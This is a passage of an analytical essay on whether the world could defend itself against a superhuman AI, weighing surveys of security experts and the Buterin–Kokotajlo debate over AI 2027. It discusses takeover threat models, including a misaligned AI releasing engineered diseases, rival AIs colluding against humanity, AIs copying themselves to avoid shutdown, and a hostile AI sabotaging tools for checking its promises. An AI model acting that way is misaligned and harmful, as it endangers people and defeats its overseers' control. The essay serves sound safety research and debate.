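Both critics reject the guarantee, but neither thinks that a superhuman AI would get through every defence. Dickson expects verification to help make cars and drones safer, but wants people to look elsewhere for protection against the worst threats. Hatfield-Dodds wants developers to use whatever combination of methods works to reach high confidence in safety before they build an AI that could cause a catastrophe.

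The eradication of smallpox gives some support to this position. People achieved it by 1980 with vaccination, a method that dates from 1796, about a century before anyone discovered viruses. They needed a working vaccine and a way to find the remaining cases, not a specification of a healthy body. Buterin's proposals for defending against disease and misinformation don't depend on a complete model of people either. But no adversary was studying the smallpox campaign and planning around it, as a hostile AI could, so its success is only weak evidence that similar methods would stop an engineered disease.

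Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds doubt proof but can still hope for a defence, because they don't share Omohundro's premise that a strong enough adversary will probably defeat any system without a proof. Ruthenis thinks a superintelligence would defeat whatever people build, with or without a proof. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are therefore not hackers in Ruthenis's sense, even though they are sceptical about proof.

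## What surveys of security practitioners and AI experts show

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both have doubts about proof but some hope for defence. A survey could show how common that combination is, but a limited search found none that asked security practitioners whether the world could withstand a superhuman AI, and none that compared people who attack systems with people who defend them or prove them correct. Researchers and companies have asked narrower questions: whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, what proofs can deliver, and why experts disagree about the dangers of AI.

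### Whether AI favours attackers

The World Economic Forum asked the most direct question in its *Widening Disparities and Growing Threats Cloud Global Cybersecurity Outlook for 2024* (2024), which surveyed respondents on whether generative AI would favour attackers or defenders over the next two years. Fewer than one in ten chose defenders. The rest include any who expected no change, as well as those who chose attackers.

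Two years later, the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) surveyed 804 people in 92 countries, including 316 heads of information security and 105 chief executives. They answered between 25 August and 1 October 2025, about six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Asked whether various cyber risks had increased, decreased or stayed the same over the past year, 87% said "AI vulnerabilities" had increased. The Forum calls this the "fastest-growing" risk, but the question didn't ask how fast any risk was growing. A weakness in a company's own chatbot would also count as an AI vulnerability, so the result doesn't show that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

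The World Economic Forum's surveys also asked respondents which issue with generative AI concerned them most. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the share choosing the growing abilities of attackers fell from 47% to 29%, while the share choosing data leaks rose from 22% to 34%. Respondents could name only one main concern, so the share choosing attackers could fall even if people worried about them as much as before. The samples also differed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the 2025 survey had 409 respondents from 57 countries, about half as many respondents as the next one.

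The Forum comes closest to measuring defensibility when it asks respondents how confident they are that their country is prepared for major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the 2026 edition, 31% were not confident, up from 26%. Even if both samples had been random, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in fifteen. Regions differ much more, with 84% of respondents confident in the Middle East and North Africa and 13% in Latin America and the Caribbean. Local infrastructure, budgets and willingness to criticise a government are more plausible explanations for that gap than attitudes to proof, which are unlikely to vary so much between regions.

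People's jobs also affect what they worry about. Chief executives ranked fraud first and AI vulnerabilities second, while heads of security ranked ransomware and supply-chain disruption highest and did not have AI vulnerabilities in their top three. Both groups defend systems, so this comparison doesn't show how people who break into systems would answer.

Channel Insider's *ISC2 Report Shows AI Excitement, Risk Worry, and Burnout* (2025) covers the 2025 workforce study by ISC2, a nonprofit that certifies security professionals. ISC2 surveyed more than 16,000 of them, and 41% named advances in AI among the technologies that would do most for security, while 52% named AI among those that could do most harm. AI ranked first on both lists. Respondents could choose several technologies, and some may have put AI on both lists, so the eleven-point difference does not show that they expect AI to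 help attackers more than defenders.

ISC2 asked about work instead in a newer survey, conducted in May 2026 with 856 professionals who use AI in their jobs. *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026) reports that 62% don't believe AI has reduced the need for basic security skills. They may be right, but ISC2 certifies those skills, so the finding also serves its interests.

### Surveys from companies that sell security

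Darktrace, which sells AI that detects attacks, reports in *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) that 87% of security leaders say AI is significantly increasing the number of threats they face, and 96% say defensive AI significantly improves their capabilities. Over 1,500 professionals took part, according to a summary of the report.

Both answers are good for Darktrace's sales. A vendor chooses what to ask, whom to ask and which results to headline, and it can leave unwelcome results unpublished. That makes vendors' surveys weak evidence even when the data are genuine. These two figures also don't show which effect is larger, since AI could be helping nearly every defender while helping attackers more.

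In 2024 Splunk, another security vendor, asked security leaders whether generative AI would help attackers or defenders more. CXO Insight ME reported that 45% expected it to favour attackers and 43% defenders. In a random sample of a thousand people, chance could shift that two-point gap by about six points either way, so the gap is too small to show which view was more common.

The Forum's report from the same year found that fewer than one in ten respondents expected AI to favor defenders. The security leaders in the two surveys probably did not differ that much in their opinions. Only 12% of Splunk's respondents chose neither side, which suggests that the surveys offered different options as well as reaching different people. Quoting only the Forum's survey can make the profession look gloomy, while quoting only Splunk's can make it look evenly divided.

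Small samples also make survey results harder to interpret. The SANS Institute, which sells security training, surveyed 536 practitioners and 57 senior executives. Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports that 95% of leaders believed attackers were already using AI, but only 16% had shifted to defending against it. If "leaders" means the 57 executives, the 16% is nine people. Even if attackers are using AI, they may not gain from it overall.

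Many practitioners already doubt their defences against ordinary criminals. In ISACA's *AI-driven cyber threats are the biggest concern for professionals*, only 7% of respondents felt extremely confident that their organisation could get through a ransomware attack in 2026. That figure leaves out anyone who was confident but not extremely so, and an organisation can fail to stop ransomware even if the world can be defended.

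### What specialists in proof expected in 2020

For Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, the sample was much closer to the proof-oriented camp. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying, building and checking systems, and include formal verification. In June 2020 the organisers invited 170 prominent specialists, and 130 answered, among them three winners of the Turing Award, computing's most famous prize. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

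| Question | Definitely | Probably | Probably not | Definitely not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can formal methods deliver improved system safety? | 92 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Can they deliver enhanced cybersecurity? | 65 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Can they deliver cheaper software development? | 19 | 41 | 30 | 5 |
| Can people design trustworthy systems without them? | 16 | 22 | 33 | 29 |
| Will alternatives such as AI eventually replace them? | 0 | 3 | 42 | 52 |

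The specialists in formal methods were noticeably surer about safety, which concerns accidents, than about cybersecurity, which concerns adversaries. Most respondents called formal methods an essential part of cybersecurity, but 17% thought they mattered only marginally. Several of those made the same argument as exploit-oriented experts, that nobody can foresee and formalise every threat, and gave side channels as an example.

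The fourth row is relevant to Omohundro's claim that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe. About 38% of these specialists thought people could definitely or probably design trustworthy systems without formal methods. Fifteen comments mentioned systems that people already trust, such as aircraft. But the question did not define "trustworthy" or mention an attacker, and some respondents had simple systems in mind.

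When asked what held formal methods back in industry, 72% of respondents chose engineers' lack of training and 67% chose the limitations of academic tools. Only 27% chose high cost with no obvious immediate benefit. They could select up to twelve reasons, so these figures show how many people recognised each obstacle, not how serious they thought it was.

Most respondents did not foresee how soon AI would change the field. When asked when to expect a major breakthrough, none said within two years, 12% said within five and 18% said within ten. A third didn't really expect one. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) says AI models "crossed a threshold with respect to formal proof" in late 2025, a little over five years after the survey. However, 38 comments in the survey did say that AI and formal methods could strengthen each other.

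A limited search found no repeat of the survey, although the conference that prompted it held its thirtieth edition in August 2025 (ter Beek, 2025). The closest thing to a successor is *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, for which Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who verify software and analysed 29 of the interviews. Twenty-two said that whether verification is worthwhile depends partly on how critical the software is, and eleven said that verification needs well-defined requirements. The study found that keeping proofs up to date as programs change is a major obstacle with no mature solution.

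One interviewee called verification "ridiculously expensive". That complaint may already be out of date, because AI has since made proofs much cheaper, but verification probably still needs well-defined requirements. More than half of the interviewees had helped develop the tools they used, so they had reason to be hopeful about verification, yet they still named limits that its critics would recognise.

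### Why 22 forecasters could not agree

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people can make better predictions, recruited 22 people with opposing views of the danger from AI and had them work together to find out why they disagreed. The project ran in April and May 2023, and FRI published its report in 2024.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports two groups' estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group, all specialists in relevant fields, put it at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly people with excellent records in general forecasting, put it at 0.12%. Their discussions barely changed either group's estimate.

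The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would, on average, bring the two sides closer. Suppose one person thinks there is a 20% risk of catastrophe and another thinks 1%, a gap of 19 points. If some event happens, they will move to 30% and 5.5%, and the gap will grow to 24.5 points. If it doesn't, they will move to 10% and 0.5%, and the gap will shrink to 9.5. If the event has a 30% chance, the average gap afterwards will be 14 points, so settling the question should remove about a quarter of the disagreement.

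The real cruxes were expected to narrow the gap much less. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap, or 5%. Almost all of the disagreement therefore depended on something other than what participants expected to learn from this crux by 2030.

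Even this crux was hard to define. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute summary on LessWrong asked whether the AI only had to start new copies when people shut one down, or also had to break into secured computing clusters, which the reader thought was much harder. Two people could agree about what an AI had done and still disagree about whether that settled the crux.

The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) drew attention to this result. Much of the dispute seems to have been about how quickly things would change. Some sceptics preferred to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. This difference in outlook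 is not the same as the one between mathematicians and hackers.

FRI did not ask whether people could secure the world. A participant could have given a low risk estimate because they trusted the defences, because they expected AI to be friendly, or because they didn't expect it to become powerful this century. The answers are also more than three years old. AI models have since begun to break into hardened networks without help, and either group might answer differently now.

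### Field's two clusters

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience of AI research or engineering, who rated their agreement with nine statements. Their answers formed two clusters. In the first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", people who expected future AIs to be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that experts overstated the risk of catastrophe and that we could always turn off a badly behaved AI. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

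These clusters group statements rather than people. Field looked for pairs of answers that tended to go together, and such pairs would appear even if most respondents were spread out between two extremes. Both sides shared some opinions. For instance, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field also measured how well people knew the field of AI safety. One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew this well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" it, which is not what its own figures show.)

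The less familiar respondents were with ideas such as scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AIs more capable than people, the less worried they tended to be. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we could always turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research.

There is little evidence for this explanation, though it may be correct. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation may also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, including three warnings about technology, and none clearly changed their opinions.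 This result doesn't support the explanation, but a few minutes' reading is a weak test of it.

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship that supported the survey. The results are more useful for suggesting explanations than for estimating how many experts hold each view.

Field's clusters do not match the two outlooks on security either. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool may still fear what a terrorist could do with it, and someone who expects AI to have its own goals may think that verified systems could contain it. Field compares the clusters with AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's 2022 distinction between "engineers", who extrapolate from the problems of existing systems, and "philosophers", who reason about the limits of very advanced ones. A person who breaks into computers for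 a living could reason in either way, so a test of Ruthenis's explanation would have to separate this difference from the one between proving and attacking.

### A survey that would test the explanation

To test whether habits of mind explain the disagreement, researchers need to know each person's outlook and whether that same person thinks the world can be defended. Garavel and colleagues did not ask about AI. Even if they had, they could not have provided this data, because they promised anonymity and deliberately did not link a respondent's answers to different questions.

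The sample should include people who verify systems, people who break into them, people who have done both, and security staff who do neither, such as those who respond to intrusions. If half of one group thought the world could be defended and 35% of another did, researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Personal invitations would help, since Garavel and colleagues chose their specialists individually and got answers from 76% of them, while Field got answers from 10%. People who attack systems for intelligence agencies may refuse to take part, and the researchers should report how many refuse.

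Job titles are not enough to measure outlook. Before mentioning AI, a survey could describe a hospital drug pump with verified software, list what the proof assumes, and ask how the respondent would spend 100 hours making the pump safer. Some would prove more of the assumptions, and others would attack the pump. The survey could also ask how likely a skilled team would be to find a dangerous flaw within a year. Factual questions about past cases, such as where the bugs in CompCert were, would show whether people with different outlooks simply know of different evidence.

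The main question has to specify the circumstances, or respondents will have different futures in mind. It might read: "Suppose that in 2036 a hostile AI is better than the best people at finding and using weaknesses of every kind. Governments have spent 1% of world output a year on defence since 2027. What is the chance that the AI could kill a tenth of humanity within a year?" Other respondents, chosen at random, would get versions with less time, less money or a weaker AI. Separate questions would ask whether any defence could work in principle and whether governments will pay for it. The survey should repeat the main question for attacks through software, biology and persuasion, since Ruthenis's explanation covers all of them.

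| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| People with different outlooks give similar answers | Outlook does not explain the disagreement |
| They differ, but only until the question fixes the AI's ability and the time available | They disagree about forecasts |
| They still differ, including within the same occupation and among people who know the same evidence | Outlook matters in the way Ruthenis supposed |
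| They differ about software but not about biology or persuasion | People do not extend the habit beyond computers |

Even the third result would not show whether pessimists choose to become hackers or hacking makes people pessimistic. A university could test whether hacking makes people pessimistic by randomly assigning volunteers to a course on verification or one on attack, then asking them the main question before the course and a year after it.

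Researchers could also borrow FRI's method and ask people in advance what would change their minds. For example, they could ask how much people's estimates would move if AI had failed to break a verified kernel by 2030, despite well-funded attempts. In 2030, they could compare the answers with what people then believed. It would be good evidence for the influence of habit if the kernel held and people who had said this would make them more hopeful did not change their estimates, or if AI broke the kernel and optimists stayed just as optimistic.

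## How much of the disagreement the two outlooks explain

No survey settles whether Ruthenis's explanation is right, so the best evidence is what people on each side have argued. The July 2025 exchange that prompted the explanation is a fair test, because if the two outlooks explain the dispute anywhere, they should explain it there.

The exchange concerned *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote. In its worse ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control of much of the world's industry. In 2030 it releases a dozen engineered diseases that spread unnoticed, and sends drones after the survivors.

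### Buterin's case that both sides would get stronger

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) accepted the scenario's timetable for the sake of argument, though he expects superhuman AI to take longer. He objected that only the attacker seems to benefit from the new technology. In the scenario, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, yet a year later people are hardly better protected against infection than they are today.

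Buterin would fit buildings with filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, which he guesses could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold. Tests that let people find out within hours that they are infected might cut it another threefold, and a modest boost to immunity might cut it by a further factor of 1.5, making an 18-fold reduction in total. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so this would bring the number down to one or less, and outbreaks would stop growing.

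Buterin's total reduction of "perhaps 10-20x" leaves little margin, since after a tenfold cut each measles patient would still infect between 1.2 and 1.8 people. Multiplying the three factors is valid only if each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone. An AI designing a disease would also know about the filters. Buterin proposes adding continuous monitoring for unfamiliar viruses, which would make it harder for a disease to reach everyone before anybody noticed.

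He argues that an AI in a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a good chance that its attack would even partly fail might deter it from trying. He doesn't claim that people would win such a war comfortably.

Such defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities, rather than one AI, must run physical security. The attacking AI must be unable to disable everyone's systems at once by hacking them, and unable to persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves. Buterin thinks the first condition may or may not be met, depending on choices governments make in the next few years, and he spends most of his effort on the other two.

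On hacking, he already believed that developers will use AI to remove the bugs from their code, a view he set out again in 2026. He expects some flaws to remain where people's intentions are complicated or where nobody cares much about security, but he thinks neither applies to the systems that keep people alive. His evidence is a graph of falling bug rates that he got by asking ChatGPT to survey the subject, which is weak support for such a broad claim. He acknowledges that he is more hopeful than most of the very clever people in cybersecurity.

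Buterin has a second argument for readers who doubt that code can be made secure. *AI 2027* describes a hundred million superintelligent copies, each thinking 2,400 times as fast as a person. If together they couldn't write code without serious flaws, he says, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario supposes. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks secure code is impossible in principle, but the copies' ability to write it helps people only if some of the copies are working for them.

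Buterin proposes defending people against persuasion by giving them an AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. An app in Taiwan already checks messages for scams and false rumours. With such an AI, a person facing a superhuman persuader would have an adviser almost as capable as the persuader. He argues that not everyone would need one in time, as long as the politicians, officials and programmers who make the crucial decisions had one.

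### What the replies turned on

Kokotajlo reposted the essay on LessWrong with comments, and others joined in. If Ruthenis is right, they should have argued mainly about whether defences have holes. Some did, but most of the discussion was about other things.

| Objection to Buterin | Who raised it | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence will find a better method than any we can list | Demski | Holes in defences |
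| A hostile AI would sabotage any tools it gave us for checking its promises | Ruthenis | Holes in defences |
| The AIs that build the defences would be on the attacker's side | Demski, Kokotajlo | Who controls those AIs |
| A friendly AI six months behind would probably lose | Kokotajlo | The length of the leader's advantage |
| Rival AIs may be misaligned too, and may join forces | Finnveden, Kokotajlo | Whether rivals are aligned |
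| People seldom build defences before a disaster | Yudkowsky | Whether anyone acts in time |

Kokotajlo granted that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, including one with bioweapons, and that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could prepare quickly enough. So he doesn't seem to think every defence is hopeless. He partly shares the hacker's outlook, since he believes that attack generally beats defence in AI, but that isn't the reason he gave most often.

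Kokotajlo mainly doubted that the friendly rival would exist, and asked who would build Buterin's loyal advisers. In the scenario's worse ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Kokotajlo imagines the leading companies buying their competitors, partnering with them or driving them out of business. The leading American company's AI isn't loyal, its Chinese rival has raced just as hard, and American officials wouldn't trust a Chinese adviser anyway. Kokotajlo also pointed out that secure computers would not be enough for a country such as France if it had to fight robot armies built by American and Chinese industry.

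Demski came closest to arguing like Ruthenis's hacker. If a superintelligence chooses its own method, showing that biology, hacking and persuasion might each fail doesn't show that people are safe. But Demski also doubted that it would help much to have many companies making the AIs that supply the defences. Even hundreds of companies would train their models with similar methods on similar data, so their AIs might share faults.

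Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, hadn't read Buterin's essay when he replied. He was addressing anyone who expects defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI. Some people had developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk them out of those delusions. He added that even after Covid-19, governments had not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous. A mathematician who believes every layer of the world can be secured could agree with all of this, because it concerns what people bother to do.

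Buterin and Kokotajlo also agreed about policy far more than opposed outlooks would suggest. Buterin drew seven conclusions, among them that slowing AI down is good and that racing to beat China is risky. Kokotajlo said he might disagree with only one, that defenders should "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves. He also prefers armour where it is practical, but he thinks the most powerful AI is more like murder, which societies deal with by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armour.

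### Six months, and rivals who might collude

Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had an aligned AI. He doubted this would happen, because he expected the work of making an AI safe to put a careful company more than three months behind. Davidson replied that filters, factories and takeovers all take years, so six months shouldn't matter much.

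Their disagreement depends on how fast AI improves. If its abilities double every year, a company six months behind has an AI about 70% as capable as the leader's. If they double every two months, that company's AI is only an eighth as capable. A person's opinion of formal verification has no bearing on which rate is right.

The two outlooks can affect how dangerous people think an attacker's lead in AI would be, even when they agree on its length. Kokotajlo feared that the stronger AI would think of a strategy that the weaker one had missed. But if the defenders had a sound proof that a system was secure, there would be no strategy of the relevant kind left to find, and the attacker's lead would no longer matter for that system.

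Finnveden, also commenting on Kokotajlo's post, was more worried that several capable AIs, none of them aligned, could overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't side with people and inform on the others. Another reader suggested that an AI expecting a third of the spoils from a three-way conspiracy might do better by accepting 80% from humanity. Davidson added that people can use courts and contracts to make their promises credible, while AIs plotting a coup have shown one another that they break rules.

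Finnveden thought that people would probably not make such an offer, even if it would save them, and that at some point they would be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth. *AI safety mindset*, an article on LessWrong, is similarly skeptical of any plan to control AIs by setting them against each other. It says superintelligences can probably find ways to cooperate, and advises the planner to imagine being one of them and refusing to lose.

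That advice applies the hacker's habit to an arrangement among AIs rather than to a program. Counting every doubt in the discussion as a suspicion that some layer leaks could therefore save Ruthenis's explanation, but the explanation would then predict nothing, because anyone who doubts a defence would be thinking like a hacker by definition.

Ruthenis also made an exception for superintelligence in the original claim, which was that nothing less is likely to build a complicated system that can withstand attack. Buterin assumes that the defenders have superhuman AI. Both could be right about what such an AI can build and still disagree about whether the defenders would have one they could trust.

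### The same habit, different conclusions

Outlook does not seem to explain the wider dispute, because some people who expect attackers to find every flaw still have hope for defence. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs because they expect attackers to find every flaw. Schneier, who named the security mindset, predicts in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that AI will eventually make software much more secure.

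Yudkowsky fits Ruthenis's pattern better. He wrote MIRI's dialogue on the security mindset, and he is among the best-known people warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Some people also draw on their software security experience to argue for taking the danger seriously. In *Security Mindset*, elspood, who has attacked and defended computer systems professionally since 2000, argues that a system has only the security features somebody designed into it, so alignment won't happen by accident either. In *Thoughts on Superintelligence Security*, maraoz describes a vulnerability as a mismatch between what programmers intend and what their program does, and says this is the right way to think about superhuman AI.

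Both mainly address whether the AI will turn out as its makers intend. Someone can accept their arguments and still think the rest of the world could withstand an AI that turned out badly.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025), Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence because the harm an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea, for example, has more than 50 nuclear bombs. With its present weapons, it might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger.

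Barak suggests thinking of intelligence roughly as an amount of computing power, some of which goes to attackers and some to defenders. The present balance can continue as long as the defenders have a large enough advantage. The advantage they need might change, since AI may help one side more than the other. Suppose defenders have 90 units and attackers have 10. The defenders can manage if stopping one unit of attack takes five units of defence, but not if it takes 20. Barak expects the resources needed for an attack to rise faster than its size, and thinks that exterminating humanity would remain extremely hard.

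The comparison with North Korea is only partly reassuring, because its leaders want to stay alive and can't copy themselves. A reader of Barak's essay also objected that the number of people one malicious person can kill seems to grow as technology advances. Barak agrees that if only one superintelligence existed and it wanted to destroy humanity, "we'd be doomed".

Barak is a theorist who expects humanity to survive, which seems to fit Ruthenis's explanation, but his hope doesn't depend on people being able to seal every layer. He wants several imperfect layers of protection and thinks detecting misuse matters more than preventing it. He quotes a former colleague who said that burglars avoid a house because of its alarm rather than its lock. Barak and Kokotajlo agree that a single dominant hostile AI would win, but disagree about how likely it is that aligned AIs will be strong enough to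 prevent that.

### Asking for a working demonstration

A security researcher who reports a flaw usually has to show that it works. Some people on LessWrong cite this custom to argue that nobody should believe in a danger from AI before seeing it cause a real problem. Another commenter, who does take the danger seriously, conceded that the security mindset can't by itself establish that superhuman AI is coming. A careful engineer wouldn't redesign a password system to stop mind-reading hackers unless someone had given a reason to think hackers can read minds.

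It is fair to demand this of anyone who answers every proposed defence by saying that a superintelligence would find a way round it, because no defence could satisfy them.

But waiting for a full demonstration can leave no time to prepare. Barak mentions MD5, which computes a short fingerprint of a file so that people can tell whether anyone has changed it. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5 in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it as late as 2020. Anyone who started replacing it in 1996 had eight years to finish before those attacks appeared.

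For the largest dangers, a complete demonstration would be the catastrophe itself, and anyone who worked out a detailed plan for causing one would have a good reason not to publish it. People can demonstrate the separate steps, however. In AISI's test, for example, AI models broke into a hardened network without help. That result should move a sceptic who doubted that AI could do this, but it provides little evidence about whether the same models could turn access to computers into mass death.

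Defenders can face the same demand. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write three to five pages describing a version of *AI 2027* in which the defences work, including who builds them and when. He predicted that Buterin would have trouble with the loyal advisers, because by the time anyone could build them, the misaligned AI might already be undermining whoever tried. Hatfield-Dodds wanted a working example from advocates of guaranteed safety.

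The hackers' side of computer security customarily demands a demonstration. This custom can support either conclusion about whether the world can be secured against superhuman AI, depending on who has to provide the demonstration.

### Ruthenis in 2026

Ruthenis's own views show how much conclusions can vary under the same outlook. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis wrote in 2026 that the current type of AI could become superhuman at hacking, with no obvious limit, but that the peak of hacking was "just not that scary". Ruthenis thought it might cause a very bad global disaster, and would more likely cause something milder, but would not end the world.

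Developers improve this type of AI largely by trial and error on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming, hacking and mathematics, and Ruthenis thinks the resulting skills carry over poorly to other work. To exterminate humanity, AIs would first have to control a great many weapons, robots and factories, and then coordinate a long plan without anyone stopping them. Ruthenis guesses that reaching that point would take five years or more, and that an earlier attempt would probably end in a disaster that left survivors determined to get rid of AI.

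Several readers disagreed with Ruthenis. One thought that an AI with unsupervised control of several countries' armed forces could kill billions by ordinary means. Another pointed out that individuals have seized enormous power without inventing anything. Ruthenis also relied on a judgement that AI's mathematical results, however impressive, had contained no really new ideas. AI mathematics is advancing so fast that such a judgement can soon be out of date.

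None of this contradicts what Ruthenis wrote in 2025, because that was about superintelligence. But Ruthenis, with the same low opinion of the world's defences in both cases, was much less worried about one kind of AI than the other because of a forecast of what each could do.

People can also expect nearly the same events and still disagree about whether defence would work, because they count different outcomes as success. A very bad global disaster is still a catastrophe, so Ruthenis's 2026 view doesn't imply that the world is defensible. Buterin was content to show that an attack would probably not kill everyone at once. Kokotajlo agreed that Buterin's measures might achieve this, but said they would not stop Consensus-1 from winning the war that followed.

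### Changing the odds

One reader replied to Ruthenis that the crux of the debate is how much each possible measure would improve the odds, since most people don't need to know whether the world can be made perfectly secure. The reader counted using the mathematician's methods as one of the most important measures, and argued that breaking things is useful mainly when people work out the root cause and build systems clear enough to incorporate the lesson.

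This lets people with very different expectations agree on what to do. Suppose three people accept an estimate that a programme to verify critical software would halve the odds of catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe without the programme | Chance with it | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 33% | 17 |
| 90% | 82% | 8 |

All three should want the programme if it is cheap. If it is very expensive, they may still disagree, because it would do about seven times as much good if the second person is right as it would if the first is.

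A large improvement in the odds can also barely change the outcome. In the earlier example, the attacker needs to break into only one of ten systems and has an even chance with each. Making five of them unbreakable improves the odds that all ten hold from 1:1,023 to 1:31, which is 33 times better, but the attacker still gets in 97% of the time. A hacker who expects a superintelligence to have many ways in can therefore accept that verification improves the odds and still think it won't save anyone by itself.

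Even so, the reply corrects a real fault in the debate. "Every layer leaks" is an argument against the claim that a defence will be perfect, and hardly anyone makes that claim. Buterin doesn't, and neither does Dougherty, who wants to use proofs to slow down an escaped AI. To argue against their proposals, a pessimist has to say how many other ways into a system would remain and how easily an attacker could use them.

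### Whether outlook still matters when other things are equal

If the two outlooks explain the disagreement well, a person's outlook should predict their conclusion, even among people who agree about the AI's abilities, the time available and whose side the other AIs are on.

The people discussed so far don't sort neatly.

| | Thinks defence may well succeed | Expects defence to fail |
|---|---|---|
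| Thinks people or friendly AIs could close the important holes | Buterin, Tegmark and Omohundro | Kokotajlo, if the leading AIs are misaligned |
| Expects holes to remain | Barak, Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds | Ruthenis, Yudkowsky |

Every combination occurs, so neither outlook commits anyone to a conclusion. But we can't estimate how strongly outlook and conclusion go together from eight or nine outspoken people. In a larger group, most people might well fall into the top left and bottom right, as Ruthenis would expect.

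The second requirement is harder to check because people rarely hold everything else equal when they argue. To see why this matters, suppose a successful defence requires three things to happen, and an optimist and a pessimist estimate the chance of each, given that the earlier ones have happened.

| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| A capable AI works honestly for the defenders | 80% | 20% |
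| People put the defences in place in time | 70% | 30% |
| The defences hold | 90% | 50% |
| All three | 50% | 3% |

The optimist's final figure is about 17 times the pessimist's. The first row contributes a factor of 4, the second 2.3 and the third 1.8. Whether someone thinks like a mathematician or a hacker most directly affects the third. If the optimist convinced the pessimist that the defences were 90% likely to hold, the pessimist's total would rise only from 3% to about 5%. If the pessimist accepted the optimist's figure in the first row instead, the total would rise to 12%.

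These figures are invented, and with other figures the third row could matter most. It would explain the whole gap between two people who agreed on the first two. Engineers arguing about whether to trust a verified kernel are roughly in that position, and the contrast between mathematicians and hackers was originally about that sort of question. But most of the argument between Buterin and his critics concerned the first two rows. Kokotajlo's reasons in particular would still hold if somebody proved that secure code is possible.

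Outlook could also affect the first two rows. Someone used to looking for what could go wrong may be more inclined to expect that rival AIs will collude or that governments will act too late. If so, outlook explains more of the disagreement than the calculation suggests. But general pessimism would produce the same answers, as would knowing a lot about how governments work. The exchange doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody in it had to say what they would believe if the AIs were friendly and the defences were already in place.

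On this evidence, the two outlooks explain part of the disagreement about whether defences would hold once built, but much less of the disagreement about whether anyone would build them. Ruthenis claimed only an impression that many disagreements, not necessarily all, were "downstream" of the two mindsets. That impression is reasonable for arguments about software, but it fits the exchange that prompted it rather badly.

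### Judging an argument by its author's habits

Even a perfect explanation of why people disagree would not show who is right. Dismissing Buterin as a mathematician who trusts his abstractions, or Yudkowsky as someone trained to see attacks everywhere, does not help determine whether a filter reduces infections or whether two AIs would collude.

Knowing whether an expert favors proofs or exploits can help a reader decide what to check first. Someone who favors proofs may have left something out of the specification, so it makes sense to ask what the proof assumes. If the expert favors exploits, a reader can ask how the attacker got in, since the attack may rely on access that real attackers seldom get. The answers then have to come from the system itself. People found the mistake in OCB2's proof by checking whether the method obeyed its own rule, which anyone could have done without knowing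 what sort of person designed it.
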